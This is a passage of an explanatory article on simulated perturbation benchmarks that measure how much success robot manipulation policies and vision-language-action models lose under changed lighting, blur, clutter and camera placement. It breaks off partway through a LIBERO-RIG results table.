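# Perturbation benchmarks in simulation for robot manipulation robustness

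## Testing a robot policy by changing its simulated world

A perturbation benchmark tests programs that control robot arms. The tester starts with a task that a program already performs well in a physics simulator, such as putting a bottle in a basket, then changes one property of the simulated scene or robot, such as the lighting or the position of a camera, and measures the share of its successes that the program loses. Such benchmarks date back to at least 2021. Most of the recent ones start from LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks on which the best programs now succeed in nearly every attempt, so the standard score has little room to show further improvement.

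### How a policy learns a task

The program under test is a policy, a learned function that takes in camera images, readings of the robot's own state and often a written instruction, and outputs the next motion. In Hugging Face's *LIBERO* documentation, the policy receives one image from a scene camera, which views the whole workspace, and one from a wrist camera on the robot's hand. It also receives eight numbers for the hand's position and orientation and the state of the gripper. It returns seven numbers between −1 and 1, six for the change in the hand's pose and one for the gripper.

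Policies of this kind mostly learn by imitation. A person steers the arm through the task by remote control while a computer records the images and the person's command at every step. Training then adjusts the policy until, given the same images, it produces commands close to the recorded ones. This method is called behaviour cloning. Its known weakness is that a small error can move the arm into a situation that no demonstration covered, where the policy's next command is likely to be worse.

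A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy that starts from a vision-language model, a network already trained on images and text from the internet, and then learns to output robot actions. Developers hope the robot inherits some of the breadth of that internet data. *Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026) points out that the robot data that shape the policy's behaviour are still small in comparison, even for models like OpenVLA, whose developers trained it on more than 900,000 demonstrations. Before testing a VLA on particular tasks, developers usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on demonstrations of those tasks.

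The simulator computes the physics, renders the camera images and checks whether the robot succeeded. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) defines each goal as a list of conditions on the simulated objects. For the instruction "open the top drawer of the cabinet and put the bowl in it", the conditions are Open(top drawer) and In(bowl, top drawer). An episode, which is one attempt from one starting arrangement, succeeds once both conditions hold and fails if it reaches the step limit first. The result doesn't depend on how the bowl got there, so clumsy and neat successes count equally.

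### The standard LIBERO test

Liu and colleagues built LIBERO's 130 tasks for another purpose. They wanted to study lifelong learning, in which a robot learns tasks one after another and should not forget the earlier ones. VLA developers kept the tasks, dropped the sequence and settled on four suites of ten tasks each:

- In LIBERO-Spatial the robot always puts a black bowl on a plate, but the scene holds two identical bowls and only their location tells them apart.
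- In LIBERO-Object it puts a different item in a basket each time. *TGRPO* (2025), a paper on fine-tuning VLAs, lists alphabet soup, salad dressing, ketchup and milk among them.
- LIBERO-Goal keeps the objects and their layout and varies what the robot should do with them.
- LIBERO-Long, also known as LIBERO-10, consists of longer tasks with several steps.

The robot is a Franka Panda, a common research arm, simulated in the physics engine MuJoCo. Its normal control rate is 20 commands per second (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *LIBERO-RIG*).

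Developers first fine-tune the policy on the demonstrations, of which Liu and colleagues recorded 50 per task. They then load the first task, restore one of its 50 fixed starting arrangements and let the policy run until the success check passes or time runs out. Hugging Face's *LIBERO-plus* documentation sets the limit at 280 steps for the Spatial and Object suites, 300 for Goal and 520 for Long, or 14 to 26 seconds at 20 commands per second. Fifty starts for each of ten tasks make 500 episodes per suite and 2,000 across the four suites. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a typical modern result of 1,935 successes in 2,000 episodes (96.75%), including all 500 on Object and 460 of 500 on Long.

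The number of episodes varies between evaluations. Hugging Face recommends ten per task, 400 in total, while *GeoAlign* (2026) reports 2,000 per suite. The number matters because recent policies score close to 100%. In *GeoAlign*'s comparison, OpenVLA averages 76.5%, the later π0 94.2% and GeoAlign itself 99.0%. If episodes are treated as independent, a true success rate of 95% has a margin of error of about two percentage points either way at 400 episodes and one at 2,000, so many of the differences between leading policies are too small to mean much.

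Such a score shows less than it seems to, because the test tasks are the training tasks. As *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out, the instruction, visual surroundings, set of objects and success check all stay the same. Only the objects' starting positions change, and only slightly. In the scene file that Liu and colleagues print for the drawer task, the bowl starts within a five-centimetre square, always at the same rotation, and the cabinet starts within a two-centimetre square. *LIBERO-X* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds that most scenes are used for only one or a few tasks, and that the demonstrations of each task follow much the same path.

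A policy that finds the bowl in the image and reaches for it could score above 95%. So could one that has learned a stock motion towards the bowl's usual position, with small corrections, and nobody could tell the two apart from the score. A high score does show that a policy can control a gripper precisely, but only with one set of camera positions, one style of lighting, one table and one choice of wording. Zhou and colleagues, who saw scores above 90% fall to zero outside those conditions, regard the standard figures as inflated.

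### What a perturbation changes

Zhou and colleagues specify exactly what a tester alters by writing a task as a triple, T = (l, e, G), where l is the instruction, e is the environment and G is the success check, which returns 1 if the current state satisfies the instruction and 0 otherwise. The environment, e = (W, O, R₀), consists of the visual surroundings W (such as background, textures and lighting), the objects O and their initial arrangement R₀. A policy's score on T is the probability that G returns 1 at some step before the time limit.

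A perturbation is a function that takes T and returns a new task that differs in one component. Repainting the table changes only W, recolouring the bowl changes only O, moving the bowl changes only R₀, and paraphrasing the instruction changes only l. The comparison is fair because G stays fixed, so the robot has the same job to do. Zhou and colleagues also include a "task" perturbation, which changes the goal. Their formula for it alters only G, but in practice the instruction has to change too, since the policy has no other way to learn of the new goal. They limit the size of every change, and several later suites grade changes by size into severity levels.

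The triple (W, O, R₀) does not include the robot, so it cannot represent a bent camera bracket or a motor that responds too weakly. These faults instead alter the step that turns the state of the world into images or the step that turns a command into motion. Cui and colleagues perturb only these two steps and keep LIBERO's instructions, objects, starting arrangements and success checks unchanged.

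Pumacay, Krishna and colleagues (2024), in *THE COLOSSEUM*, describe the same idea in the language of statistics. Let x be what the policy receives and y the action it should take, and write p for the distribution in training and p′ for the one at test time. Their perturbations are meant to satisfy

p′(x) ≠ p(x), while p′(y | x) = p(y | x).

Changing the simulated world affects which inputs the policy receives, but not the right action for a given input. Statisticians call this covariate shift. A policy that had learned the right action for every possible input would perform just as well after the change, so a drop in performance suggests that training did not cover some of the new inputs well enough.

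A new tablecloth fits this definition, but some other perturbations do not, including COLOSSEUM's changes to object mass and friction. A heavier block can look identical to a light one yet need a firmer grip, so the right action for the same image changes. The mismatch is clearer for what Cui and colleagues call latent faults, which affect only the robot's motion or its reported state and leave the camera images of a given scene unchanged. If every command executes at half strength, the right command is twice as large as before. No policy could infer this from the current image, and it can correct itself only after later images show the arm falling short. A drop in success under such faults is partly a failure to adapt during the episode, which is a separate problem from poor training coverage.

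### One episode, run twice

*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) pairs every perturbed episode with an unperturbed one that has the same task and random seed. For example, a policy given the instruction "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" is run once with motion blur and once without.

In the clean run, the simulator places the objects according to the seed and renders the images. The policy returns its motions, the arm carries out ten steps of them, and the simulator renders the new view. This cycle repeats for at most 220 steps. Suppose the bottle ends up in the basket. For the perturbed run, the simulator restores the same task with the same seed, so the bottle starts in the same place. The only difference is a filter that blurs each image before the policy receives it, which changes neither the simulated scene nor the success check. The first blurred image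 may lead to a slightly different first motion. The runs then diverge, since the arm is in a different place and the next image would differ even without the blur. Suppose the gripper now closes beside the bottle and time runs out. The pair then counts as one success lost to motion blur, including the effects of everything that followed from the first deviation.

One pair of clean and perturbed episodes proves little, because some policies choose their actions partly at random and can fail from a start they solved earlier. Chen and colleagues therefore run 40 tasks with five seeds each, which gives 200 clean episodes, and compare them with 200 perturbed episodes for every combination of perturbation and severity level. The comparison can be summarized by the drop, which is the clean success rate minus the perturbed one in percentage points, and by retention, which is the perturbed rate divided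 by the clean one. For example, a hypothetical policy that succeeds in 190 clean episodes and 95 perturbed ones has a drop of 47.5 points and a retention of 50%. Some episodes fail when clean but succeed when perturbed, and each of these cancels one that does the opposite, so both figures show only the net change.

Researchers run these tests in simulation mainly because they can repeat a scene exactly. Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023), who also tested a real robot, note in *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation* how hard it is to put a physical object back precisely where it was. The other reason is that simulation allows many more trials. Cui and colleagues ran 881,500 episodes, too many for any laboratory to run by hand.

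### The benchmarks and the policies they test

*KitchenShift* (Xing, Gupta and colleagues) varied the lighting, camera view, object orientation and other features of a simulated kitchen. *Factor World* (Xie and colleagues) and *COLOSSEUM* (Pumacay and colleagues) followed, with *COLOSSEUM* adding physical properties. After LIBERO became the usual benchmark for VLAs, Zhou and colleagues perturbed its tasks directly, and *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did so on a larger scale, with about 10,000 variants. In 2026, *Colosseum V2* added two-armed tasks, *LIBERO-X* applied changes cumulatively, *LIBERO-RIG* focused on hardware, and *LIBERO-MOR* covered everything from the camera signal to the delivery of commands.

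| Suite | Introduced by | Year | Simulator | Axes | Tasks | Policies tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KitchenShift | Xing and colleagues | 2021 | Isaac Sim | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Factor World | Xie and colleagues | 2023 | MuJoCo | 11 | 19 (3 studied) | 2 |
| COLOSSEUM | Pumacay and colleagues | 2024 | CoppeliaSim (RLBench) | 14 | 20 | 5 |
| LIBERO-PRO | Zhou and colleagues | 2025 | MuJoCo | 5 | 40 | 3 |
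| LIBERO-Plus | Fei and colleagues | 2025 | MuJoCo | 7 | 40 | 10 |
| Colosseum V2 | Morgan and colleagues | 2026 | ManiSkill | 19 | 28 | 2 |
| LIBERO-X | Wang and colleagues | 2026 | MuJoCo | 5 cumulative levels | 600 in training | 5 |
| LIBERO-RIG | Cui and colleagues | 2026 | MuJoCo | 11 | 40 | 9 |
| LIBERO-MOR | Chen and colleagues | 2026 | MuJoCo | 22 | 40 | 7 |

An axis is one property that a suite varies. The numbers in that column are hard to compare because each team divides properties into axes differently. Six of COLOSSEUM's 14 axes are the colour, texture and size of two objects, whereas extra clutter and a displaced target together make up one axis in LIBERO-Plus. The list also omits some suites. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) focuses on visual faults that arise while the robot is moving, such as stale camera images, and *Dismantling the Illusion of Vision-Language-Action Models Competence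 via Explicit Distributional Shifts* introduces another suite, LIBERO-Gen.

The benchmarks differ in where their policies come from, which the table does not show. LIBERO-PRO, LIBERO-Plus, LIBERO-RIG and LIBERO-MOR mostly download finished policies and test them unchanged. COLOSSEUM, Colosseum V2 and LIBERO-X first train or fine-tune policies on their own demonstrations, so their results also depend on those demonstrations.

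Seven policies appear repeatedly. OpenVLA, the earliest VLA among them, splits each motion into discrete tokens and predicts them one at a time, as a language model predicts words. It uses only the scene camera. OpenVLA-OFT is the same model fine-tuned differently. It predicts a chunk of continuous motions in one pass, and its usual version also uses the wrist camera. π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, produces its chunks by flow matching, which turns random noise into a motion step by step. Its successor, π0.5, had broader training that included internet data and subtask planning.

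X-VLA, designed to work across many types of robot, outputs the hand's target pose, whereas LIBERO's default is a change from the current pose. NORA is a small open VLA that, like OpenVLA, relies on the scene camera. ACT (Action Chunking Transformer) learns chunks of motion from demonstrations of the tasks, without vision-language pretraining. It is a useful comparison because it is not a VLA.

These names refer to model designs, but a benchmark tests a checkpoint, which is one saved set of trained weights. Zhou and colleagues used four checkpoints of OpenVLA, each trained on a different LIBERO suite, but only one of π0. Success rates reported under the same name can differ even on clean tasks. OpenVLA-OFT succeeds in 97.1% of episodes in Fei and colleagues' tests, 96.6% in Cui and colleagues' and 92.5% in Chen and colleagues'. The gap may be partly due to chance, since Chen and colleagues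 ran only 200 clean episodes, and partly due to their limit of 220 steps, when LIBERO-Long usually allows 520. A drop or a retention figure is therefore meaningful only relative to a clean score from the same checkpoint in the same set-up.

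## Changes in lighting, textures, clutter and image quality

The simplest perturbations change only how a scene looks, for example by turning a wooden table to marble, making the light red or placing a stray mug nearby. A tester can edit the simulated scene, which changes the image from every camera, so a red lamp also reddens the arm and the highlights on the bowl. The tester can instead edit the rendered image, for example with a blur filter, to imitate a fault in the camera.

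### How testers change the appearance

In COLOSSEUM, Pumacay and colleagues distinguish the object the robot handles, such as a wine bottle, from the object that receives it, such as a rack. They recolour either one at random from 20 colours or wrap it in one of 213 texture images. They also apply these textures to the table and walls. Some objects consist of several joined shapes that the simulator cannot retexture, so the handled object's texture changes in only ten of the 20 tasks. For lighting, they draw red, green and blue values between 0 and 0.5 and apply them to all three lamps around the scene, which can leave it nearly black or strongly tinted. Clutter comes from 78 models of household objects, and the documentation describes this change as spawning a random object in the robot's workspace.

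For LIBERO-Plus, Fei and colleagues edit the file that describes the simulated scene. They change one of four properties of the light: its colour, its direction, the strength of the highlights it leaves on shiny surfaces, or whether the arm and the objects cast shadows. Background changes replace the walls, using a collection of 950 textures, or the surface of the table or floor. A third axis, sensor noise, corrupts the finished image in one of five ways, each with five strengths. Fei and colleagues give these settings:

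- Motion blur smears the image along a line, as if the camera had moved during the exposure. The radius of the smear grows from 5 to 35.
- Gaussian blur imitates poor focus. Each pixel becomes a weighted average of its surroundings, where a pixel at distance d has a weight proportional to exp(−d²/2σ²). The spread σ grows from 1 to 10.
- Zoom blur averages copies of the image at increasing magnification, up to 1.11 times at the weakest setting and 1.56 times at the strongest.
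- Fog lays a bright haze over the image and lowers its contrast. Its density grows from 0.5 to 5.
- Glass blur displaces pixels, by 1 at the weakest setting and 5 at the strongest, as if the camera looked through textured glass.

### The first rankings

Xie and colleagues published an early ranking of such changes in 2023. In their Factor World simulation, they trained policies on three tasks (moving a block to a goal, moving a block between bins and opening a door), then tested them on 100 new values of one factor at a time. New distractor objects and new lighting reduced success the least. New backgrounds reduced it somewhat more, and new table textures more still. New object textures were about as hard as new camera positions. The order was similar on their real robot, except that new backgrounds were the easiest change.

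The training data already varied each factor, so the test was whether a policy trained on several tabletops, for example, could handle a new one. The hardest factor lowered the success rate by about 40 percentage points with five training environments, but with 100 environments every factor lowered it by less than 10. Randomly cropping the training images also helped, even with distractors and table textures, which are unrelated to how the image is framed.

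COLOSSEUM is harsher, because its training data contain none of the perturbations. Pumacay and colleagues trained policies on 100 demonstrations per task and tested each one for 25 episodes per task and axis. Two of the policies work in three dimensions. PerAct combines colour and depth images from four cameras into a grid of coloured cubes, one centimetre wide, and picks the cube to which the gripper should move next. RVT turns the same kind of images into a cloud of points, which it redraws from new viewpoints before choosing a target. Averaging their results over the 20 tasks gives these success rates:

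| Change | PerAct (%) | RVT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 34.5 | 43.6 |
| Distractor objects | 27.1 | 18.8 |
| Colour of the handled object | 24.0 | 26.0 |
| Light colour | 29.1 | 34.0 |
| Table colour | 30.4 | 30.0 |
| Table texture | 23.2 | 45.2 |
| Wall texture | 33.5 | 46.4 |

Pumacay and colleagues report a loss of 30 to 50% across the perturbations, and name distractors, the colour of the handled object and lighting as the most harmful. The loss is relative to the clean rate, since PerAct started at 34.5 and could not have lost 50 points. The ranking is also only approximate, because the effects differ between policies. Distractors reduced RVT's successes by more than half but PerAct's by only about a fifth. A new table texture lowered PerAct's successes by a third and did not lower RVT's. Each policy was trained only once, so differences of two or three points mean little, but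 these are much larger.

The effects also varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. With distractors, RVT's success rate fell from 80% to zero for scooping up a cube with a spatula but stayed at 80% for closing a box. Recolouring the box cut the success rate for closing it to 8%. Both policies take colour as an input alongside shape, so they may have learned to find some objects mainly by colour.

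The other three policies rarely succeed even on clean tasks. R3M and MVP are image encoders pretrained on real-world pictures and video, to which Pumacay and colleagues attached a small network that outputs the robot's next pose. They succeed in about 3% of clean episodes, so a few extra failures produce a large percentage drop. Pumacay and colleagues conclude that 3D policies are better and more robust than these 2D ones. The 3D policies are clearly better, but they also receive depth images and have more than ten times as many trainable parameters, so the result doesn't show that the 3D representation causes the difference.

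They also suggest that MVP resists distractors because its pretraining images were cluttered. Its average success rate rose from 3.4% to 3.8% when distractors appeared, a difference of about two episodes in 500. Most of the change in individual task results came from two tasks that offset each other: success at closing a laptop rose from 8% to 40%, and success at closing a box fell from 40% to 8%. The overall difference is too small to support a claim about pretraining. VoxPoser, which uses a language model to write code for the robot without training on the tasks, succeeds at only two of them. On one of these, sliding a block to a target, the perturbations made almost no difference on average.

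### Lighting and the wrist camera

The policies in LIBERO-Plus start from much higher clean scores, which makes their losses easier to interpret. Fei and colleagues tested ten:

| Policy | Clean (%) | Light (%) | Background (%) | Noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 |
| NORA | 87.9 | 31.0 | 50.5 | 17.6 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 29.4 | 14.5 | 12.2 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 |
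| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, all suites together | 97.6 | 91.6 | 83.6 | 76.3 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 87.9 | 90.4 | 73.8 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 |

WorldVLA also learns to predict the next camera image, UniVLA plans in a learned set of abstract actions, RIPT-VLA is OpenVLA-OFT with additional reinforcement learning, and π0-fast outputs compressed action tokens. The average drop across the ten policies is 23 points for backgrounds, 30 for lighting and 40 for noise, but individual policies vary widely. OpenVLA drops 72 points under new lighting, while OpenVLA-OFT drops 11.

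These scores come from Fei and colleagues' initial analysis. Before releasing the benchmark, they removed variants that most policies solved and rebalanced the rest, which changed some scores considerably. For example, NORA's success rate under new lighting is 31.0% in the analysis and 45.7% in the released benchmark, so comparisons need to use only one set of scores.

OpenVLA, NORA and WorldVLA, which lose the most success under new lighting, receive images only from the scene camera. To test whether the missing wrist camera was responsible, Fei and colleagues took policies that withstand lighting changes well and replaced their camera images with black frames. With every image black, success fell almost to zero, so these policies were not just replaying a memorized motion. With only the scene camera's images black, three policies still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of episodes using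 the wrist camera alone.

Fei and colleagues infer that lighting mainly alters the scene camera's view, while the wrist camera's close-up stays fairly stable and keeps showing where the gripper is relative to the object. The black-frame test shows that the wrist image contains enough information to finish many tasks, but not that this image stays stable under new lighting. The lighting edits change the simulated scene, so they affect both cameras' images.

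Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT without wrist images, which allows a more direct comparison. Lighting changes lower the standard version's score by 11 points and the other version's by 27, while noise lowers them by 20 and 44. The wrist camera therefore does seem to help, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the original OpenVLA also lacks one and loses 72 points under lighting changes. The wrist camera doesn't help against new backgrounds, which lower OpenVLA-OFT's score by less than five points with or without it.

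### Why the suites disagree about lighting

The lighting results in COLOSSEUM and LIBERO-Plus are closer than the papers' summaries suggest. Pumacay and colleagues list lighting among the most harmful changes, whereas Fei and colleagues describe policies as relatively resilient to it. Under new lighting in COLOSSEUM, PerAct keeps about 84% of its clean success and RVT keeps 78%. In LIBERO-Plus, π0 keeps about 84% and OpenVLA-OFT keeps 88%.

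Much of the disagreement between LIBERO-Plus and COLOSSEUM is about how lighting ranks against other perturbations. In LIBERO-Plus, π0 loses 78 points when the camera moves and 88 when the arm's starting pose changes, so a 15-point loss from lighting looks small. Lighting ranks high in COLOSSEUM partly because the benchmark doesn't vary the arm's starting pose, and because the 3D policies it tests tolerate camera moves by rebuilding the scene from depth images.

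The tests also differ in substance. COLOSSEUM recolours all three lamps in every lighting episode and keeps every colour channel at or below half strength. LIBERO-Plus divides its lighting episodes among four kinds of edit, and switching off the shadows is probably a milder change than turning the light red. The policies differ too. PerAct and RVT receive depth, which lighting doesn't affect in a simulator, but have no large-scale pretraining on robot data. The LIBERO-Plus policies mostly have that pretraining but use only colour images. Factor World, where lighting was also among the easier changes, varied the light during training and avoided the darkest and brightest settings. Running the same policies through the lighting changes of both COLOSSEUM and LIBERO-Plus would separate these explanations. Until someone does, lighting has been shown to be harmful or harmless only for particular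 combinations of lamps, cameras and policies.

### Blur and blocked views

Pooling five kinds of image corruption into one noise score hides how differently policies respond to each. Chen and colleagues report them separately in LIBERO-MOR. Averaged over three severity levels, retention under motion blur runs from 2% for UniVLA to 69% for TBD-VLA, a policy that fills in masked action tokens block by block. The levels smear the image over 5, 9 and 15 pixels in a random direction:

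| Policy | Clean (%) | 5 pixels (%) | 9 pixels (%) | 15 pixels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniVLA | 79.0 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5 | 56.0 | 26.5 | 2.0 |
| π0.5 | 97.0 | 65.0 | 34.5 | 0.5 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 95.0 | 63.0 | 63.5 | 53.0 |
| TBD-VLA | 95.5 | 65.5 | 66.5 | 64.5 |

π0.5 has the best clean score of the seven policies that Chen and colleagues tested, and the best average over all their perturbations, yet strong blur reduces it to one success in 200 episodes. Gaussian blur shows the same pattern. At σ = 4, π0.5 fails every time, while TBD-VLA still succeeds in 55.5% of episodes. UniVLA is also unusually sensitive to JPEG compression, the ordinary method for shrinking photographs: it falls from 50.5% at quality 90 to 5% at quality 20, while OpenVLA-OFT stays above 60%. A developer who knew only the average score could easily pick the wrong policy for a robot with a cheap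 or shaky camera.

However, the results suggest that something besides the named perturbation differs between the clean and perturbed runs. π0.5's success rate falls from 97% to about 74% at the mildest setting of brightness, pixel noise and compression alike, although compression at quality 90 is hard to see. TBD-VLA loses about 30 points in the same conditions. When Chen and colleagues add objects to the scene, π0.5 succeeds in 75.5% of episodes with one extra object but 93% with five. They discuss chance and task-specific effects as reasons for reversals between levels, but these would not produce such a similar loss across unrelated changes.

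Comparing severity levels with each other is therefore safer than comparing them with the clean score. By that comparison, the collapse of π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT under stronger blur is real. UniVLA's failure under the mildest blur is also real, since it still reaches 57% under mild pixel noise. TBD-VLA's retention of 69%, however, may mean that blur did not harm it.

Occlusion is the most damaging of the 22 perturbations in LIBERO-MOR. A polygon covers 10%, 20% or 40% of the image, and the seven policies retain 33% of their clean success on average, with a range of 23% to 44%. π0.5 falls from 62% at the smallest mask to 21.5% at the largest. Every policy declines steeply as the mask grows, so the harm isn't an artefact of the clean reference. Some of it may be unavoidable, because a mask can hide an object completely, while blur leaves it in the image.

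The results for blur also seem to conflict with LIBERO-Plus, where π0 loses only 15 points to noise even though σ goes up to 10. That 15-point loss is an average over five corruptions and five strengths. A blur of four pixels removes more detail from a small image than from a large one, so settings in pixels are comparable between suites only if the images are the same size.

### Clutter that gets in the way

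Extra objects can distract the policy, which may mistake them for the target or otherwise respond to them, or they can block the arm. Most suites test only for distraction. Fei and colleagues add unfamiliar objects from a set of 416 and find that five of their ten policies, including π0 and UniVLA, lose very little performance. In LIBERO-MOR, extra objects are the mildest of the 22 perturbations. RVT's heavy losses in COLOSSEUM look like the exception, perhaps because it learned from scratch on scenes that never contained such objects.

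*RoboPRO* (Li, Eret and colleagues, 2026) tests how policies handle obstructions. A two-armed robot works in four furnished rooms, and the simulator places 6 to 15 objects in the space the arm passed through during a successful demonstration. About 70% of the objects are tall, such as bottles and plant pots. A policy that has learned to ignore everything except its target will knock them over.

Clutter lowers success from 70% to 61% for π0.5, from 60% to 47% for π0 and from 50% to 40% for X-VLA. The share of episodes in which the robot moves another object by more than a centimetre, or noticeably turns it, rises from 3% to between 27% and 37%. Many of those episodes still count as successes under the ordinary check. If success also requires avoiding harmful contact, π0.5's success rate in clutter is 48% instead of 61%.

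Going from zero to six clutter objects cuts collision-free success by 16 points for π0.5 and 21 for X-VLA, and going from six to 15 changes it little. A test with a single crowded setting would therefore detect most of the drop.

These drops are smaller than they would be for a policy trained without such obstacles, because half of the 16,000 training demonstrations included them. Li and colleagues measured the difference by training π0.5 on sets of 8,000 demonstrations and testing it on 12 tasks. When trained only on clean scenes, it succeeded in 71% of clean episodes but only 24% of cluttered ones. With an equal mix of clean and cluttered demonstrations, it succeeded in 78% of clean episodes and 50% of cluttered ones. Avoiding an obstacle requires a different path, and demonstrations in clean scenes contain no examples of such paths.

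In the same rooms, Li and colleagues gave shelves, cabinets and fridges textures drawn from 1,000 unseen images per type of object, changed how shiny the table was, and swapped in unfamiliar obstacles and targets. Averaged over these changes, no policy's success moved by more than one point. New lighting, blur and small random shifts of the image raised success by three or four points on average. They attribute this partly to chance and suggest that the shifting image may make the policy realign the arm more often.

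A simpler explanation for the lack of harm is that the settings are mild. The blur has σ = 0.5, the weakest level in LIBERO-MOR, and the lighting multiplies colours by 0.4 to 1.8, so the scene never gets close to dark. The texture result is harder to explain this way, and it is consistent with OpenVLA-OFT's small loss to new backgrounds in LIBERO-Plus. But WorldVLA loses 65 points to new backgrounds in the same benchmark, so only some VLAs are robust to changes in walls and tabletops.

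## Moving and turning the cameras

Moving the scene camera, unlike repainting the table, changes where the bowl appears in the image. The policy then needs a different mapping from image to arm movement, although nothing on the table has changed, and most policies handle this poorly. In LIBERO-Plus, camera changes lowered the ten policies' scores by 62 points on average, the largest drop on any of the benchmark's seven axes.

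### How testers move a camera

Testers usually place the scene camera on an imaginary sphere around the workspace. The azimuth around the table and the elevation above it set the camera's direction from the centre, and the radius sets its distance. Testers can also keep the camera in place and turn it left or right, tilt it up or down, or roll it. They can zoom the picture by changing the field of view, the angle that the lens takes in. The wrist camera travels with the hand, so testers twist its mounting bracket or slide the bracket along the arm.

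| Change | COLOSSEUM | LIBERO-Plus | LIBERO-RIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | up to 0.1 along each axis | 15° to 75° on the sphere | 5° to 50° on the sphere |
| Distance | part of the shift above | 1.01 to 2 times the original | 1.05 to 1.6 times nearer or farther |
| Orientation | up to 0.05 about each axis | 2° to 10° | 2° to 25° |
| Field of view | not varied | no range given | 2° to 18° wider or narrower than 45° |
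| Wrist mount | not varied | not varied | 1° to 15° and 2 to 30 mm |

COLOSSEUM's limits are 10 cm for camera position and about 3° for rotation, if they are in the simulator's usual units of metres and radians. For a camera one metre away, a 10 cm sideways shift is about 6° of arc, close to the mildest level of LIBERO-RIG. Cui and colleagues change position and distance together, so when a camera moves 50° around the sphere, its distance also changes by a factor of 1.6. They then aim the camera at the centre again.

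There are two reasons to be careful with COLOSSEUM's finding that PerAct and RVT tolerate camera changes. The offsets were small, and both policies rebuild the scene from depth images, which works only if the camera's pose is known. In their real-robot tests, Pumacay and colleagues recalibrated the front camera after moving it. If someone bumped the camera and nobody noticed, the whole rebuilt scene would be out of place.

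### Why the old motion no longer fits

Write s for the physical state of the scene and robot, c for the camera's settings and h(s, c) for the resulting image. *Selective Cross-View Consistency for World Action Models* (2026) calls a policy robust to viewpoint if its distribution over actions,

π(a | h(s, c), q, ℓ),

stays the same for every c in the range of interest, where q is the robot's reported state and ℓ the instruction. This is the right demand only because the commands use coordinates fixed to the robot's base, which does not move with the camera.

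The difficulty is that the image uses the camera's coordinates. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *From Fixed to Free Cameras*, write the link between the two as

Δp_b = R Δp_c,

where Δp_c is a small hand movement as seen from the camera, Δp_b is the same movement in base coordinates, and R is the rotation between them. Nobody gives R to the policy. If the camera never moves during training, R is a constant, and the policy can absorb it into a fixed rule such as "if the mug is left of the gripper in the image, move this way". Turn the viewpoint 15° around the robot and the rule sends the hand 15° off course, which is about 8 cm after a 30 cm reach.

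The success rate of π0, trained from one viewpoint on RLBench tasks, fell from 65.3% to 6.3% after a 15° camera rotation, even though the whole scene stayed in view. Heading 15° off course should not cause such a large drop by itself, because the hand still gets closer to its target and each new image gives the policy a chance to correct. The policy has probably also learned to match positions in the image to positions on the table, and the new images probably differ too much from its training images for its corrections to work.

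To test their explanation, Li and colleagues built CamVLA, which predicts the motion in camera coordinates, estimates the rotation R from the image and multiplies the two. They trained it and an ordinary π0 on views spaced 15° apart and tested them on views in between, never more than 5° from a trained one. Ordinary π0 succeeded in 33.2% of episodes and the CamVLA version in 51.4%. On a real arm, a 15° rotation reduced ordinary π0's success rate from 63.3% to 16.0% and the CamVLA version's from 79.0% to 29.3%. The CamVLA version kept a larger share of its successes, but its success rate fell by about as many percentage points, so the hidden rotation seems to be only part of the problem.

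*Observer-Actor* (2025), which concerns robots that choose their own viewpoint, compares expressing motions in camera coordinates with expressing them in robot coordinates and giving the policy the camera pose as an extra input. With camera coordinates, the robot succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts with a mug and 4 of 10 with a hammer. With robot coordinates and the camera pose, it succeeded in 1 of 10 with the mug and none with the hammer. The paper also warns that if the training views are too alike, the policy may ignore the image and replay much the same path relative to the camera.

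A policy can still do the task after the camera moves, as long as the image shows enough of the robot to reveal where the camera is. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on shifted views and other changes, and it succeeds in 92.8% of LIBERO-Plus's camera episodes.

### LIBERO-Plus and the missing wrist camera

Without such training, the results range from almost total failure to a moderate loss. OpenVLA falls to 1.1%, WorldVLA to 0.3%, NORA to 4.0% and UniVLA to 4.3%. π0 falls from 94.2% to 15.8%. OpenVLA-OFT falls from 97.1% to 59.7%, and two closely related models, its all-suites version and RIPT-VLA, finish within two points of that score. π0-fast loses the least, falling from 85.5% to 66.4%.

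When the scene camera moves, OpenVLA-OFT loses 37.4 points, while its version without a wrist camera loses 78.5, dropping from 95.3% to 16.8%. The wrist image roughly halves the loss because the wrist camera keeps its place on the hand, so the learned relation between its image and the hand's motion still holds. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) hides the wrist image throughout its tests to isolate the effect of the scene camera.

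A wrist camera doesn't guarantee this protection, though, since π0 has one too and loses 78 points. Fei and colleagues attribute the robustness of π0 and π0-fast to their diverse training, an explanation that fits π0-fast's camera result but not π0's.

### LIBERO-RIG's four camera axes

Cui and colleagues test the four kinds of camera change separately. The table gives success rates averaged over the five severity levels. OFT-Plus is OpenVLA-OFT with extra training on LIBERO-Plus's perturbations. Cosmos Policy and LingBot-VA start from models that predict video, and MolmoAct writes out a reasoning trace before it acts. LingBot-VA's success rates cover only LIBERO-Long.

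| Policy | Clean (%) | Scene camera turned (%) | Scene camera moved (%) | Field of view (%) | Wrist mount (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 86.7 | 74.2 | 92.9 | 67.4 |
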